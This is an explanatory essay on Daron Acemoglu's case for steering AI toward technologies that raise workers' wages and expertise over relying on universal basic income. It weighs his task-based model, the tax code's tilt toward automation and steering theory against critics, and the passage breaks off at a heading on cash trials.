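# Acemoglu's case for steering AI toward workers instead of relying on universal basic income

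## The claim, and how technology raises or lowers wages

When machines take over paid work, a society can respond in two ways. It can let firms build whatever technology earns them most, then tax the winners and give money to the losers, which economists call redistribution. Or it can use taxes, subsidies, rules and norms to change which technologies firms develop and adopt, so that employers keep needing people and paying them well. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues for steering artificial intelligence (AI) in this second way, often with his MIT colleagues Simon Johnson and David Autor. He also wants a stronger safety net, but he rejects a plan in which AI replaces workers and a universal basic income then supports them.

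A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no test of income and no duty to work. The idea is much older than AI, but it has been revived by fear of automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. Andrew Yang sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination in the US, and *The Freedom Dividend*, a page on his Yang2020 campaign site, promised every American adult $1,000 a month. UPI (2019) reported that he built his platform around the worry that AI and other new technologies would destroy millions of jobs within a decade. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were talking in similar terms, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that long-term income support, perhaps a UBI, would probably be necessary if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor. Elon Musk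 predicted a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI had come to think that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and favored giving citizens an ownership stake in what AI produces. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) sees the underlying question as how the wider population will share in the wealth if a few companies can produce more with fewer workers.

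Acemoglu has developed his case over several years. In a 2019 column, *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer*, he called UBI a flawed and very expensive idea and asked for measures to create middle-class jobs instead, though he conceded that UBI would be preferable if the only alternative were mass impoverishment. In *Redesigning AI* (2021), which MIT's business school excerpted as *The AI road not taken*, he challenged the broader view that markets should choose the technology and governments should redistribute afterwards, describing redistribution as "a supporting pillar, not the main engine of shared prosperity." In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, drew on a thousand years of history to argue that workers do not gain from new technology automatically. In February 2026, *Building pro-worker artificial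 intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) proposed steering toward AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. Acemoglu restated the case that July in an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. According to the Chinese version on 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026), he expected AI to be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. If that forecast proves badly wrong, the world moves closer to the one case in which he conceded that UBI is preferable.

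### Tasks, and who does them

In the usual textbook model, output depends on the amounts of labor and capital, and new technology makes one or the other more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, instead break production into tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and much else, and firms assign each of these tasks either to people or to capital, which includes machines and software. A welding robot moves the task of welding from people to capital without making human welders any better at it.

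This removal of tasks from workers is the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs, since firms adopt it where capital is cheaper than labor, and cheaper production means more output and more demand for people in the tasks that remain human. Acemoglu and Restrepo call that the productivity effect, and nothing guarantees that it outweighs displacement. Other technologies create new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that calls for human skill. New tasks bring people back into production (the reinstatement effect) and raise productivity as well, so in this model they always increase the demand for labor. One identity ties the effects together:

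Total labor income = labor share × output

The labor share is the part of income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Automation increases output and reduces labor's share of it.

Suppose a hypothetical economy produces 100 units of output through 100 equally weighted tasks, of which people do 60. The labor share is 60 percent, so workers earn 60 units. If firms automate 10 of the human tasks, the labor share falls to 50 percent, and output must rise by 20 percent, to 120, for labor income to return to 60. If automation raises output by only 5 percent, workers receive half of 105, or 52.5. If firms instead automate nothing and a new technology adds 10 human tasks, people do 70 of 110 tasks, the labor share rises to about 64 percent, and labor income rises even if output does not.

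The arithmetic assumes that each task takes a fixed fraction of total spending, a special case in which labor's share of income equals its share of tasks. Even without that assumption, automation lowers an industry's labor share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and new tasks raise it, however easily one task can substitute for another.

Nineteenth-century American farming shows how these effects combine. The labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual labor. Yet total demand for labor grew. Activity moved into industry, which used more labor per dollar of output. New factory and clerical jobs also helped raise industry's labor share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

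Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the United States since the Second World War, using total private-sector pay divided by population as their measure of labor demand.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

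New tasks almost exactly offset automation in the earlier period but made up only half of the loss in the later one. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer this, because nobody has a direct count of tasks. They took the change in each industry's labor share, removed what changes in wages and capital costs could explain, and treated the remainder as displacement where it was negative and reinstatement where it was positive. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained the power to raise prices or hold down pay, the result would look like automation. They did find support for their estimates in separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries.

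Even if we take the figures at face value, most of the slowdown in pay growth came with slower productivity growth, which accounts for 0.86 of the 1.17 percentage points by which growth in pay per head fell. An explanation based on tasks must therefore also cover why productivity did so poorly while automation was speeding up.

### The productivity bandwagon and so-so automation

Many people expect technology to raise wages automatically, a belief that Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call the "productivity bandwagon" in *Rebalancing AI*. In a UNESCO lecture, which Le Grand Continent published as *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), Acemoglu argued that this belief depends on two steps. Higher productivity must lead firms to want more workers, and that demand must then raise pay. He thinks each step sometimes holds and sometimes fails.

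Higher productivity may not lead firms to hire more workers. "Productivity" usually means average output per worker, but an employer deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, the amount one more worker would add. Acemoglu illustrates the difference with an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs a man to feed the dog and a dog to keep the man away from the equipment. If better equipment doubles output, average productivity doubles too, but the owner still has no reason to hire a second man.

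Higher demand for workers can fail to raise their pay where they cannot bargain or leave. Medieval windmills raised productivity in some tasks more than tenfold, but landowners monopolized the mills and peasants saw little of the gain. Eli Whitney's cotton gin made the American South the world's largest cotton exporter, but conditions got worse for most of the enslaved people who grew the cotton.

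These last two examples are better evidence about power than about the choice of technology, because a different machine would not have freed the serfs or the slaves. The same is true of Sweden. Acemoglu cites it because wage inequality fell there while it had access to the same technologies as the United States, but an advocate of redistribution or stronger unions could use that fact just as well. The economist Noah Smith, reviewing *Power and Progress* on his blog Noahpinion (*Book review*), goes further and denies that the book's history supports a story of out-of-touch technologists hurting workers by inventing the wrong things. The car industry supports Acemoglu's case better. Henry Ford's plants automated heavily, but mass production also needed many people for repair, engineering, accounting and clerical work, and employment boomed. Later car factories added robots without creating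 a comparable number of new tasks.

On this account, productivity growth is missing because of so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. Acemoglu and Johnson's standard example is the self-checkout kiosk, which moves the work of scanning items from cashiers to customers. The store employs fewer cashiers, but groceries do not become much cheaper and food production does not expand, so no new demand for labor appears elsewhere to make up for the lost jobs. Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* notes that the kiosks probably do raise productivity somewhat, but the argument only requires the gain to be small.

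Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that brilliant machines threaten wages less than mediocre ones do. The gain from automating a task comes from the difference in cost between people and the machine, so it is small where wages are low or the machine is only slightly better. In the invented economy above, with wages and capital costs held fixed, output would rise by just the 5 percent that left workers worse off if machines did the ten automated tasks for almost 40 percent less than people. To produce the 20 percent rise, machines would have to do those tasks for about a sixth of the human cost.

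### Five kinds of technological change

The 2026 paper turns this reasoning into a test for particular technologies. Acemoglu and his co-authors begin with expertise, the specific know-how a task requires. Expertise pays well only if it is necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training. The authors then sort technologies by their effects on the value of expertise and the labor share, taking most of their examples from electrical work.

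| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Clip-on blood oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
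| New task-creating | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

All five raise productivity. A better cable stripper lets an electrician finish sooner, but if the price of an installation then falls faster than the number of installations grows, electricians earn less. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2019 that better tools for existing tasks generally raise the total demand for labor. The 2026 test is stricter because it depends on what happens to the people who have the affected skill. The oxygen meter lets a medical technician take a reading that used to require a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse, which is good for technicians and possibly bad for the people who did the work before. Fiber-optic networks required installers with knowledge that nobody had needed before. That raised the value of expertise without lowering the value of anyone else's, and it gave more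 of the work to people. This is why the authors count only new task creation as unambiguously pro-worker.

Their own evidence does not fully support the word "unambiguously." More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, so new work matters a great deal overall. But some of it pays badly. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, where the necessary skills were already abundant. New work can also go to people other than those who lost work to automation. After 1980, automation hit factory and clerical jobs hardest, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require far more formal education.

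Acemoglu and his coauthors illustrate the differences with three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000 in 2024. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct each step of an inspection or repair, so that an untrained person can do it. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because their training would no longer be scarce. The tool would still help people who could now enter the trade from worse-paid jobs. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi driving. The number of drivers in the United States rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average.

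The second tool, the AMT Assistant, requires a trained mechanic. It suggests tests and procedures, handles paperwork and offers practice on realistic faults, so that mechanics can take on rare and complicated problems. It also lets juniors do what only veterans could before, which exposes the veterans to competition, so the authors treat it as partly expertise-leveling. AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from incumbents. The authors call this tool unequivocally pro-worker but admit that such cases may be rare. It is a slightly odd model for AI policy, though, because the new tasks come from the growth of spaceflight and the AI only helps people reach them sooner.

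The economist Joshua Gans complained in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that the paper had left him unsure what the term means, and the categories are hard to apply to real cases. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has built an assistant that diagnoses faults and drafts maintenance reports, and it reportedly halved the average time engineers spend on a report. Doing an old task in half the time is labor augmentation, which Acemoglu and colleagues rate as ambiguous. They class the tool as pro-worker because it also lets engineers take on assignments that were previously too hard for them, and they treat these as new tasks.

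## Why markets may choose the wrong AI, and whether policy can correct them

Economists who would leave the choice of technology to markets can accept that AI will lower some people's wages and still argue that a larger economy can afford to compensate them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with complementary workers, whose wages rise as AI improves, and substitutable workers, whose wages fall even in absolute terms. Total output grows, so a tax on the complementary workers can fund a subsidy that leaves everyone better off. The tax doesn't reduce output in this model because people work the same amount whatever their take-home pay.

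Suppose a country can choose between two technologies. With the first, it produces 100 units, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. With the second, it produces 110, of which workers get 50 and owners get 60. If the government can move income at no cost, it should choose the second and transfer 12 units from owners to workers. Workers then have 62 and owners have 48, so both have more than under the first technology.

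Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a much more general version of this in 1971. Their production efficiency theorem holds that a government should not redistribute income by distorting how firms produce if it can separately tax every good and every kind of labor and capital. With these taxes, the government controls what people take home from each kind of work, whatever employers pay. If a new technology raises output, the government can keep all take-home wages and consumer prices unchanged and still have extra output to share. A tax on robots would only reduce that extra output.

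No government has that many taxes. Stiglitz (2019) calls the conditions very restrictive, since they also require wide powers to tax profits and rents. Jacquet and Lehmann (2025), in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, argue that what matters is whether the tax system can target the income from each factor separately. Scandinavian countries tax wages and capital income on separate schedules, so they can offset a change that raises output but favors capital. They cannot offset a change that raises skilled workers' wages and lowers unskilled workers' wages, because both groups face the same schedule for labor income. AI poses both problems. If it cuts translators' pay and raises surgeons', an income tax cannot offset the change because it has no separate rate for translators.

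This gap in the theorem justifies some interference with technology, but perhaps not much. Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, studied a government that must apply one income tax schedule to everyone but can also tax robots. Using Acemoglu and Restrepo's own evidence on how robots affected American wages, they calculated an efficient robot tax of 1 to 3.7 percent. In a simple example, the best tax fell as robots became cheaper, even though inequality was rising and the government cared only about the poorest. They also found that once the government can tax robots, unequal effects on wages give it no additional reason to tax or subsidize innovation.

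### When compensation is expensive

Now suppose redistribution is costly, because taxes discourage work and investment and collecting them takes resources. In the example above, workers need 10 units to get from 50 back to 60. If providing those 10 units costs owners 20, owners end up with 40, and the more productive technology has no advantage. If it costs more than 20, the country would do better with the less productive technology.

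Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University have built a theory of steering around this trade-off. In their model, people own different amounts of capital and different kinds of labor, and the choice of technology determines both total output and what each factor earns. A planner chooses the technology that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. In the simplest case, which Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) set out in an early version, the planner cannot transfer income at all and can only tax or subsidize technologies. The best tax on a technology is then

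τ = −(effect of the technology on a factor's pay) × Cov(u′, ℓ)

added up over all factors. Here u′ is the well-being a person would gain from an extra dollar, which is larger for poorer people, and ℓ is how much of the factor that person owns. If people who live from their labor are poorer than average, the covariance for labor is positive. A technology that raises wages then earns a subsidy, and one that lowers them pays a tax.

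Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) add transfers whose cost rises as the government redistributes more. When transfers are free, the best policy is to leave production alone, as Diamond and Mirrlees concluded. The more transfers cost, the more output the planner should give up to raise the earnings of poorer people directly. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) therefore find, in the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient.

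They argue that the case for steering at first gets stronger as technology makes labor less valuable, because workers are poorer and compensating them would take larger and more expensive transfers. But steering works by raising wages, so it helps less as wages shrink. A policy that raises wages by 10 percent gives workers 5 more units when they earn 50 but only 0.2 when they earn 2. Once labor's value falls below a critical threshold, this second effect outweighs the first and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. The remaining reason to steer is to make technology improve people's lives directly.

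The threshold is a point in a model, and where it lies depends on how expensive transfers are and who owns what. A government can therefore learn from the theory that the best policy will change if labor loses enough value, but not the wage at which it will change. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering AI now and using the time gained to build institutions that could distribute income without relying on jobs.

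### Why firms might not pick the most productive technology

Acemoglu thinks markets often fail to choose the most productive technology, contrary to what has been assumed so far. He gives several reasons, none of which depends on the cost of redistribution.

One reason markets may choose the wrong AI is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. A company that invents a new kind of work pays for the experiments and the training, but competitors can copy the idea and trained workers can leave. The company therefore collects only part of the value and invests too little. This is a good argument for subsidizing innovation in general. But competitors can copy robots too, so the argument justifies favoring new tasks over automation only if a larger share of the benefit from new tasks goes to others.

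The argument about good jobs starts with workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent. Take a worker who earns $30 an hour, could earn $20 in another job, and does work that a machine could do for $25. The employer saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $25 to free up labor worth $20. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents, and add that managers may automate to weaken a union. Korinek and Stiglitz derived a similar result in 2021, showing that where workers have bargaining power, firms prefer technologies that make them easier to replace, even if those technologies are somewhat less efficient. Firms also undervalue the identity, meaning and social contact that people get from work, because the market does not price these properly.

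Acemoglu also worries that companies will herd toward whichever approach is already ahead. The leading AI companies know how to build and sell automation software. Start-ups build on their platforms and often hope to sell to them, so they develop what the leaders want. These choices make sense for each firm, and few have a reason to spend years on an alternative that others would then exploit.

The norms of AI researchers push in the same direction, according to Acemoglu and his coauthors. The field's highest ambition is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." People who want to build that will put little effort into tools that make an electrician better at her job. But researchers may pursue AGI because they expect it to be enormously valuable, in which case the norm reflects an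 incentive and is not a separate failure.

The argument is weakest on measurement. Acemoglu and his coauthors concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment is split between automation and pro-worker uses, and they rely on anecdotes and an "informal assessment." They also acknowledge that pro-worker tools might be less profitable or not yet feasible, or that firms might expect AGI to make such tools obsolete. They doubt that these reasons fully explain the tilt toward automation, but they have not shown how much of it is due to market failure.

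### A tax code that favors machines

There is better evidence that taxes push firms toward automation. Suppose a task costs 80 units before tax if a worker does it and 90 if a machine does. With a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on the machine, the costs become 100 and 94.5, so the firm buys the machine even though it uses more resources. Unequal taxes can thus make so-so automation profitable when it otherwise would not be.

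*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates how heavily the United States taxes labor and capital. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports an average rate of 25 percent on labor over several decades, against 5 percent on equipment, software and buildings in the 2000s and 2010s. The rate on capital had been 15 percent in the 1990s, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that disagrees with the paper's conclusions. Brookings, summarizing the paper, puts the rate on labor higher, at more than 28.5 percent, but the gap is large on either figure.

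The usual defense of low taxes on capital is that investors respond to taxes much more strongly than workers do. Acemoglu and his coauthors reply that the two responses are "fairly comparable" in the historical evidence, according to BloombergQuint. They estimate that switching to optimal taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent but labor's share of income by only 0.78 percentage points. If that switch is politically impossible, smaller reforms could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, and an extra tax on automation would then help.

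The Tax Foundation objects that the argument leaves out the useful work people do after a machine takes over their old task. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, disputes the tax comparison. ITIF (2020) also warns that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. This is a serious objection to raising taxes on all equipment, since much of it makes workers more productive. The objection is weaker against cutting taxes on labor, which Acemoglu and his coauthors also favor. They estimate that such cuts would raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts of 2000 to 2018 did.

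Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. Firms normally deduct the cost of equipment over its useful life, but a rule called bonus depreciation lets them deduct much of it immediately, which is worth more to them. The 2017 tax law raised the immediate deduction to 100 percent. The deduction began to fall by 20 percentage points a year in 2023, but a July 2025 law permanently restored it in full and left payroll tax rates unchanged. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote in 2026 that the tax code still burdens hiring much more than automation, but they cited the 2020 estimates, so the size of the gap under the new law is uncertain.

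### What governments could do

One of the nine policies in the 2026 paper is to tax spending on hiring and training people equally with spending on equipment and software. This would change every employer's incentives without requiring officials to decide which AI is good for workers. But without that decision, the tax would treat equipment that helps workers the same as equipment that replaces them. A higher equipment tax would apply to both an electrician's cable stripper and a robot that replaces the electrician.

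Government purchasing could be more selective. Health care makes up about 18 percent of the American economy, and education about 6 percent. Public insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. Governments could buy AI tools designed to support nurses and teachers, and Medicare could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. Agencies would need far more AI expertise to do this well, so the authors propose a federal advisory unit.

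Acemoglu and his coauthors cite as a precedent a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. About 10 percent of American hospitals had them before the law, and nearly all did within a decade. This shows that public money can quickly change which technology an industry adopts. However, officials could easily check whether a hospital had electronic records, and it is much harder to check whether a diagnostic tool makes a nurse's expertise more valuable or prepares the hospital to employ fewer nurses.

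Research grants would work earlier in the process. The federal government spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and the authors would direct some of this to studying how people and AI can work together, since some combinations perform worse than either alone. They also suggest prize competitions, so that officials don't have to choose one design in advance, though they doubt that American politics would tolerate many publicly funded failures. The larger difficulty is that the most advanced research now happens at companies, which hired nearly 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

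Antitrust enforcement is meant to reduce the leading companies' control over start-ups. If regulators blocked more acquisitions and stopped predatory pricing, new firms would have more room to try other business models. That helps if the leading companies are suppressing demand for pro-worker tools, but if customers mainly want to cut their wage bills, competition will give them cheaper automation.

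Other proposals give workers more control. Unions and similar groups could have a say in how employers deploy AI, and safety rules could limit surveillance like that introduced by a call-center company in Colombia, whose software watches people working from home and reports them for eating at their desks. Acemoglu and his coauthors also want the law to give workers some ownership of their expertise, so that an employer could not freely train an AI on an employee's work and then replace her. This would strengthen her bargaining position, but it might also raise the cost of tools they favor, such as the AMT Assistant, their imaginary aid for aircraft mechanics, which learns from a vast set of cases that experienced technicians have handled.

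Finally, looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners use AI to do more of what doctors do now. Patients and nurse practitioners would probably gain, and doctors might lose. By the paper's standard, the policy is therefore ambiguous for workers, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

### Recognizing pro-worker AI in advance

Gans's first objection is to the definition. Expertise pays well only while it is scarce, and a technology that expands what many workers can do makes it less scarce, so he doubts that such a tool would reliably raise the value of what they know. He compares such technology to his own job of teaching. Nobody calls universal education anti-worker, even though mass literacy ended the privileges of the few who could read and write.

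He also argues that economists should start with something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and that none of the nine policies has an obvious link to such a failure. This criticism is too harsh on the tax proposal, which addresses a specific distortion, and on antitrust, which at least addresses the incentives of start-ups. It is fairer to the policies that require an official to favor pro-worker tools, because a tool's effects are hard to foresee. Even Acemoglu and his coauthors have this problem with Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. They consider it pro-worker but not Amazon Flex, the app that manages some of Amazon's delivery drivers, although the two are probably built on similar technology. They say the difference lies in intention, and they cannot predict whether employers will end up using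 Empowerment Companion in the same way as Flex.

A planner who wants to raise wages may not know even which kind of technology to subsidize. In the 2021 version of their model, Korinek and Stiglitz found that the planner should favor technologies that make machines more productive over those that make workers more productive if capital and labor complement each other strongly, the case they consider more plausible. Better machines then make workers scarcer and raise their pay. The right subsidy therefore depends on how strongly capital and labor complement each other, which economists have to estimate.

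The effects over decades are even harder to predict. The Economic Innovation Group's essay *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* gives the example of mechanical telephone switches, which replaced one of the most common jobs for American women. Years later, the displaced operators were less likely to be employed, and those who had found work were mostly in worse-paid occupations. But later cohorts of young women found other jobs without a large fall in wages, and the switches eventually led to modern digital telecommunications. An official who judged the technology by its first effects might have blocked it. The essay concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone, partly because large AI companies could capture any regulator who tried to steer them. In his TLS review of *Power and Progress* (2024), Paul Seabright similarly complained that the book does not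 adequately address how hard it is to predict what a technology will do.

Acemoglu has partial answers. At a Harvard event that Ditta summarized, he accepted that the best direction is often unclear and argued that this is a reason to give the public a democratic voice in choosing it. The 2026 paper also concedes that targeting pro-worker technology "in the abstract" is difficult, so it focuses on health care and education. If young women found other jobs because offices and shops were creating them, the telephone example fits his view that automation is tolerable when enough new work appears alongside it. But that would also mean that society needed more new work, not less automation.

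Noah Smith's disagreement goes beyond the problem of prediction. In his Noahpinion review, he says the book failed to convince him that innovation needs to be steered away from automation at all. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) makes the same objection to the 2026 paper more bluntly. The dispute depends on how often automation raises productivity enough to make up for the workers it displaces. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson agree that automation can raise wages and say that nothing is fundamentally wrong with it, so they need evidence that firms now automate too much. The tax estimates provide some, but only for the excess automation that taxes cause.

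### The clean energy comparison

Clean energy is Acemoglu's favorite example of successful steering. Markets invest too little in green technology, and he argues that subsidies such as those in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act correct this. There is evidence that incentives can change what companies invent as well as what they sell. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2016) studied patents in the car industry and found that firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, developed more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before, a kind of path dependence that Acemoglu sees in AI.

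The comparison is weaker on the question of what to tax. A government can measure the carbon in a liter of fuel, which does the same harm whoever burns it, but nobody can measure displacement in a piece of software. The same program may replace workers in one company and help them in another.

Steering AI may also require less government intervention than the history of fossil fuels suggests. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, models clean and dirty technologies in which advances in one can help improve the other. These spillovers let clean technology catch up, which can prevent lock-in and remove the need for a "big push" by government. Automation and pro-worker AI are probably more alike than electric motors and combustion engines, since Acemoglu and his coauthors describe pro-worker AI as a different way to use the same technology. If so, pro-worker tools should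 benefit from most of what companies learn by building automation, and a modest subsidy might be enough to redirect some of the effort. But because the two are so similar, a company could also take the subsidy, build a pro-worker tool, and later use it to replace the people it was supposed to help.

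## Acemoglu's objections to basic income, and the replies

Acemoglu makes four main arguments against a UBI. He thinks that it costs too much for what it achieves, that cash cannot replace what people get from work besides pay, that adopting a UBI means accepting a future without enough good jobs, and that it would not last politically.

### Cost and targeting

In his 2019 column, Acemoglu calculated that paying everyone in the United States $1,000 a month would cost around $4 trillion a year, close to the entire federal budget for 2018. Without deep cuts elsewhere, federal tax revenue would have to double. His figure covers all 327 million residents, more than a fifth of them children, so a payment to adults alone would cost closer to $3 trillion. He preferred a guaranteed income that helps only people with less than $1,000 a month, at "a mere fraction" of the cost.

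Michael Howard, in *UBI: A Bad Idea?*, replied that $4 trillion is the gross cost, the total the government pays out. The net cost subtracts the taxes that recipients pay to fund their own payments. Howard thinks the net cost could be about one sixth of the gross cost, or roughly $670 billion, depending on the taxes. Millionaires would receive the payment but would pay much more in taxes to fund the program than they received.

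Take an economy of three people who earn 0, 30,000 and 90,000 a year. The government pays each of them 12,000 and raises the money with a 30 percent tax on earnings.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 120,000 |
| UBI | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Tax | 0 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 |
| Final income | 12,000 | 33,000 | 75,000 | 120,000 |
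| Net gain or loss | +12,000 | +3,000 | −15,000 | 0 |

The gross cost is 36,000, but only 15,000 moves from one person to another. A tapered grant can produce the same result with smaller sums. Suppose the government pays 12,000 to someone with no earnings and withdraws 30 cents for every dollar earned. A then gets 12,000, B gets 3,000, and the grant runs out at earnings of 40,000. A 30 percent tax on earnings above 40,000 takes 15,000 from C, which covers the whole cost. All three end up with the same incomes as under the UBI and still keep 70 cents of an extra dollar. In a comment on the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's blog post *How to debate universal basic income* (Robeyns, 2019), the economist John Quiggin wrote that a UBI and a guaranteed minimum income are essentially equivalent in their effects on incomes and on the reward for earning more.

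The $4 trillion figure therefore overstates how much money a UBI would redistribute, but it is a better guide to tax rates. B gains from the scheme overall, but she still loses 30 cents of each extra dollar she earns, on top of whatever she pays in tax for schools and roads. Acemoglu's worry that the taxes would discourage work still holds after Howard's correction, but it applies just as much to a tapered grant that produces the same incomes.

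Acemoglu's answer is to spend the money differently. In a 2021 debate with Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, he argued that $1,000 a month for people above the median income does nothing about poverty. The same funds could help the bottom 20 or 30 percent, for example by guaranteeing every adult $2,000 a month. Varoufakis (2021) published the exchange on his website as *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?*

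In the three-person economy, Acemoglu's guarantee would give A 24,000. If C pays for it, final incomes are 24,000, 30,000 and 66,000. A has twice as much as under the UBI, but B is now only 6,000 better off than if she stopped working, compared with 21,000 under the UBI. Someone who earned less than 24,000 would gain nothing from working. Acemoglu recognizes this problem and would subsidize earnings around the level where the grant runs out, much as the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) does for low-paid Americans. This would add to the cost. If the government withdrew only 50 cents of the grant for each dollar earned, B would receive 9,000 and the total cost would rise from 24,000 to 33,000.

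Every guaranteed income must trade off a high minimum, a low cost and a good reward for working. Acemoglu is right that targeting can provide a higher minimum for the same money. Advocates of a UBI would accept a somewhat lower minimum so that people get the payment automatically, because means tests are expensive to run and some poor people never apply. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), which compared 24 policies, is closer to Acemoglu's position. It recommends a negative income tax, a form of tapered grant, together with targeted industrial policy.

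### Whether cash can replace work

*Power and Progress* also argues that people are happier when they feel they contribute something, and that some would give up a considerable amount of money to keep working. Michael Roberts quotes the passage in his review. An experiment in a refugee camp supports this claim unusually directly.

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law barred them from formal jobs. They gave one randomly chosen group eight weeks of paid work. These participants walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. A second group received the same money just for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received a small fee for the survey.

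The job raised well-being by 0.21 units on an index that combined measures such as depression, stress and self-worth. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. After the eight weeks, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of these would turn down an easier activity that paid about $2.50, the average participant's savings, to do so.

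This is good evidence that work can be worth more to people than the pay. But 78 percent of the participants qualified as depressed, and they had very little else to do, so Hussam and colleagues warn against extrapolating to other places and kinds of jobs. The work also took less than eight hours a week, so people may not need full-time jobs to get the benefit.

The economist David Spencer agrees that work can give people meaning, but he thinks Acemoglu and Johnson are so concerned with preserving paid work that they ignore people's interest in having less of it. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would shorten the working week to fifteen hours by 2030. Spencer wants AI to take over drudgery so that people can do better work for fewer hours, and he thinks even so-so automation could be welcome if it does that.

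So-so automation raises productivity too little to shorten the working week much, though. If a technology raises output per hour by 2 percent, a 40-hour week can shrink by less than an hour before pay has to fall. Employers may also prefer to cut some people's jobs rather than everyone's hours. According to Spencer, Keynes counted on full employment to give workers the bargaining power to win shorter hours. Spencer's own vision would then need the strong demand for labor that Acemoglu wants to create by steering AI.

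Governments could also offer work directly. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner describe a program in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that guaranteed jobs to long-term unemployed residents. Nearly everyone accepted. Participants gained social contact, recognition and more daily structure, at a net public cost of about 220 euros per person a month. Kasy and Lehner suggest that the long-term unemployed may benefit more from a guaranteed job and most other people more from a basic income, so a country could offer both. If they are right, the value of work is an argument against relying on cash alone, but it does not show that governments must steer AI. Finding useful jobs for millions of people would, however, be much harder than finding them for the unemployed of one town.

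### What the cash trials found

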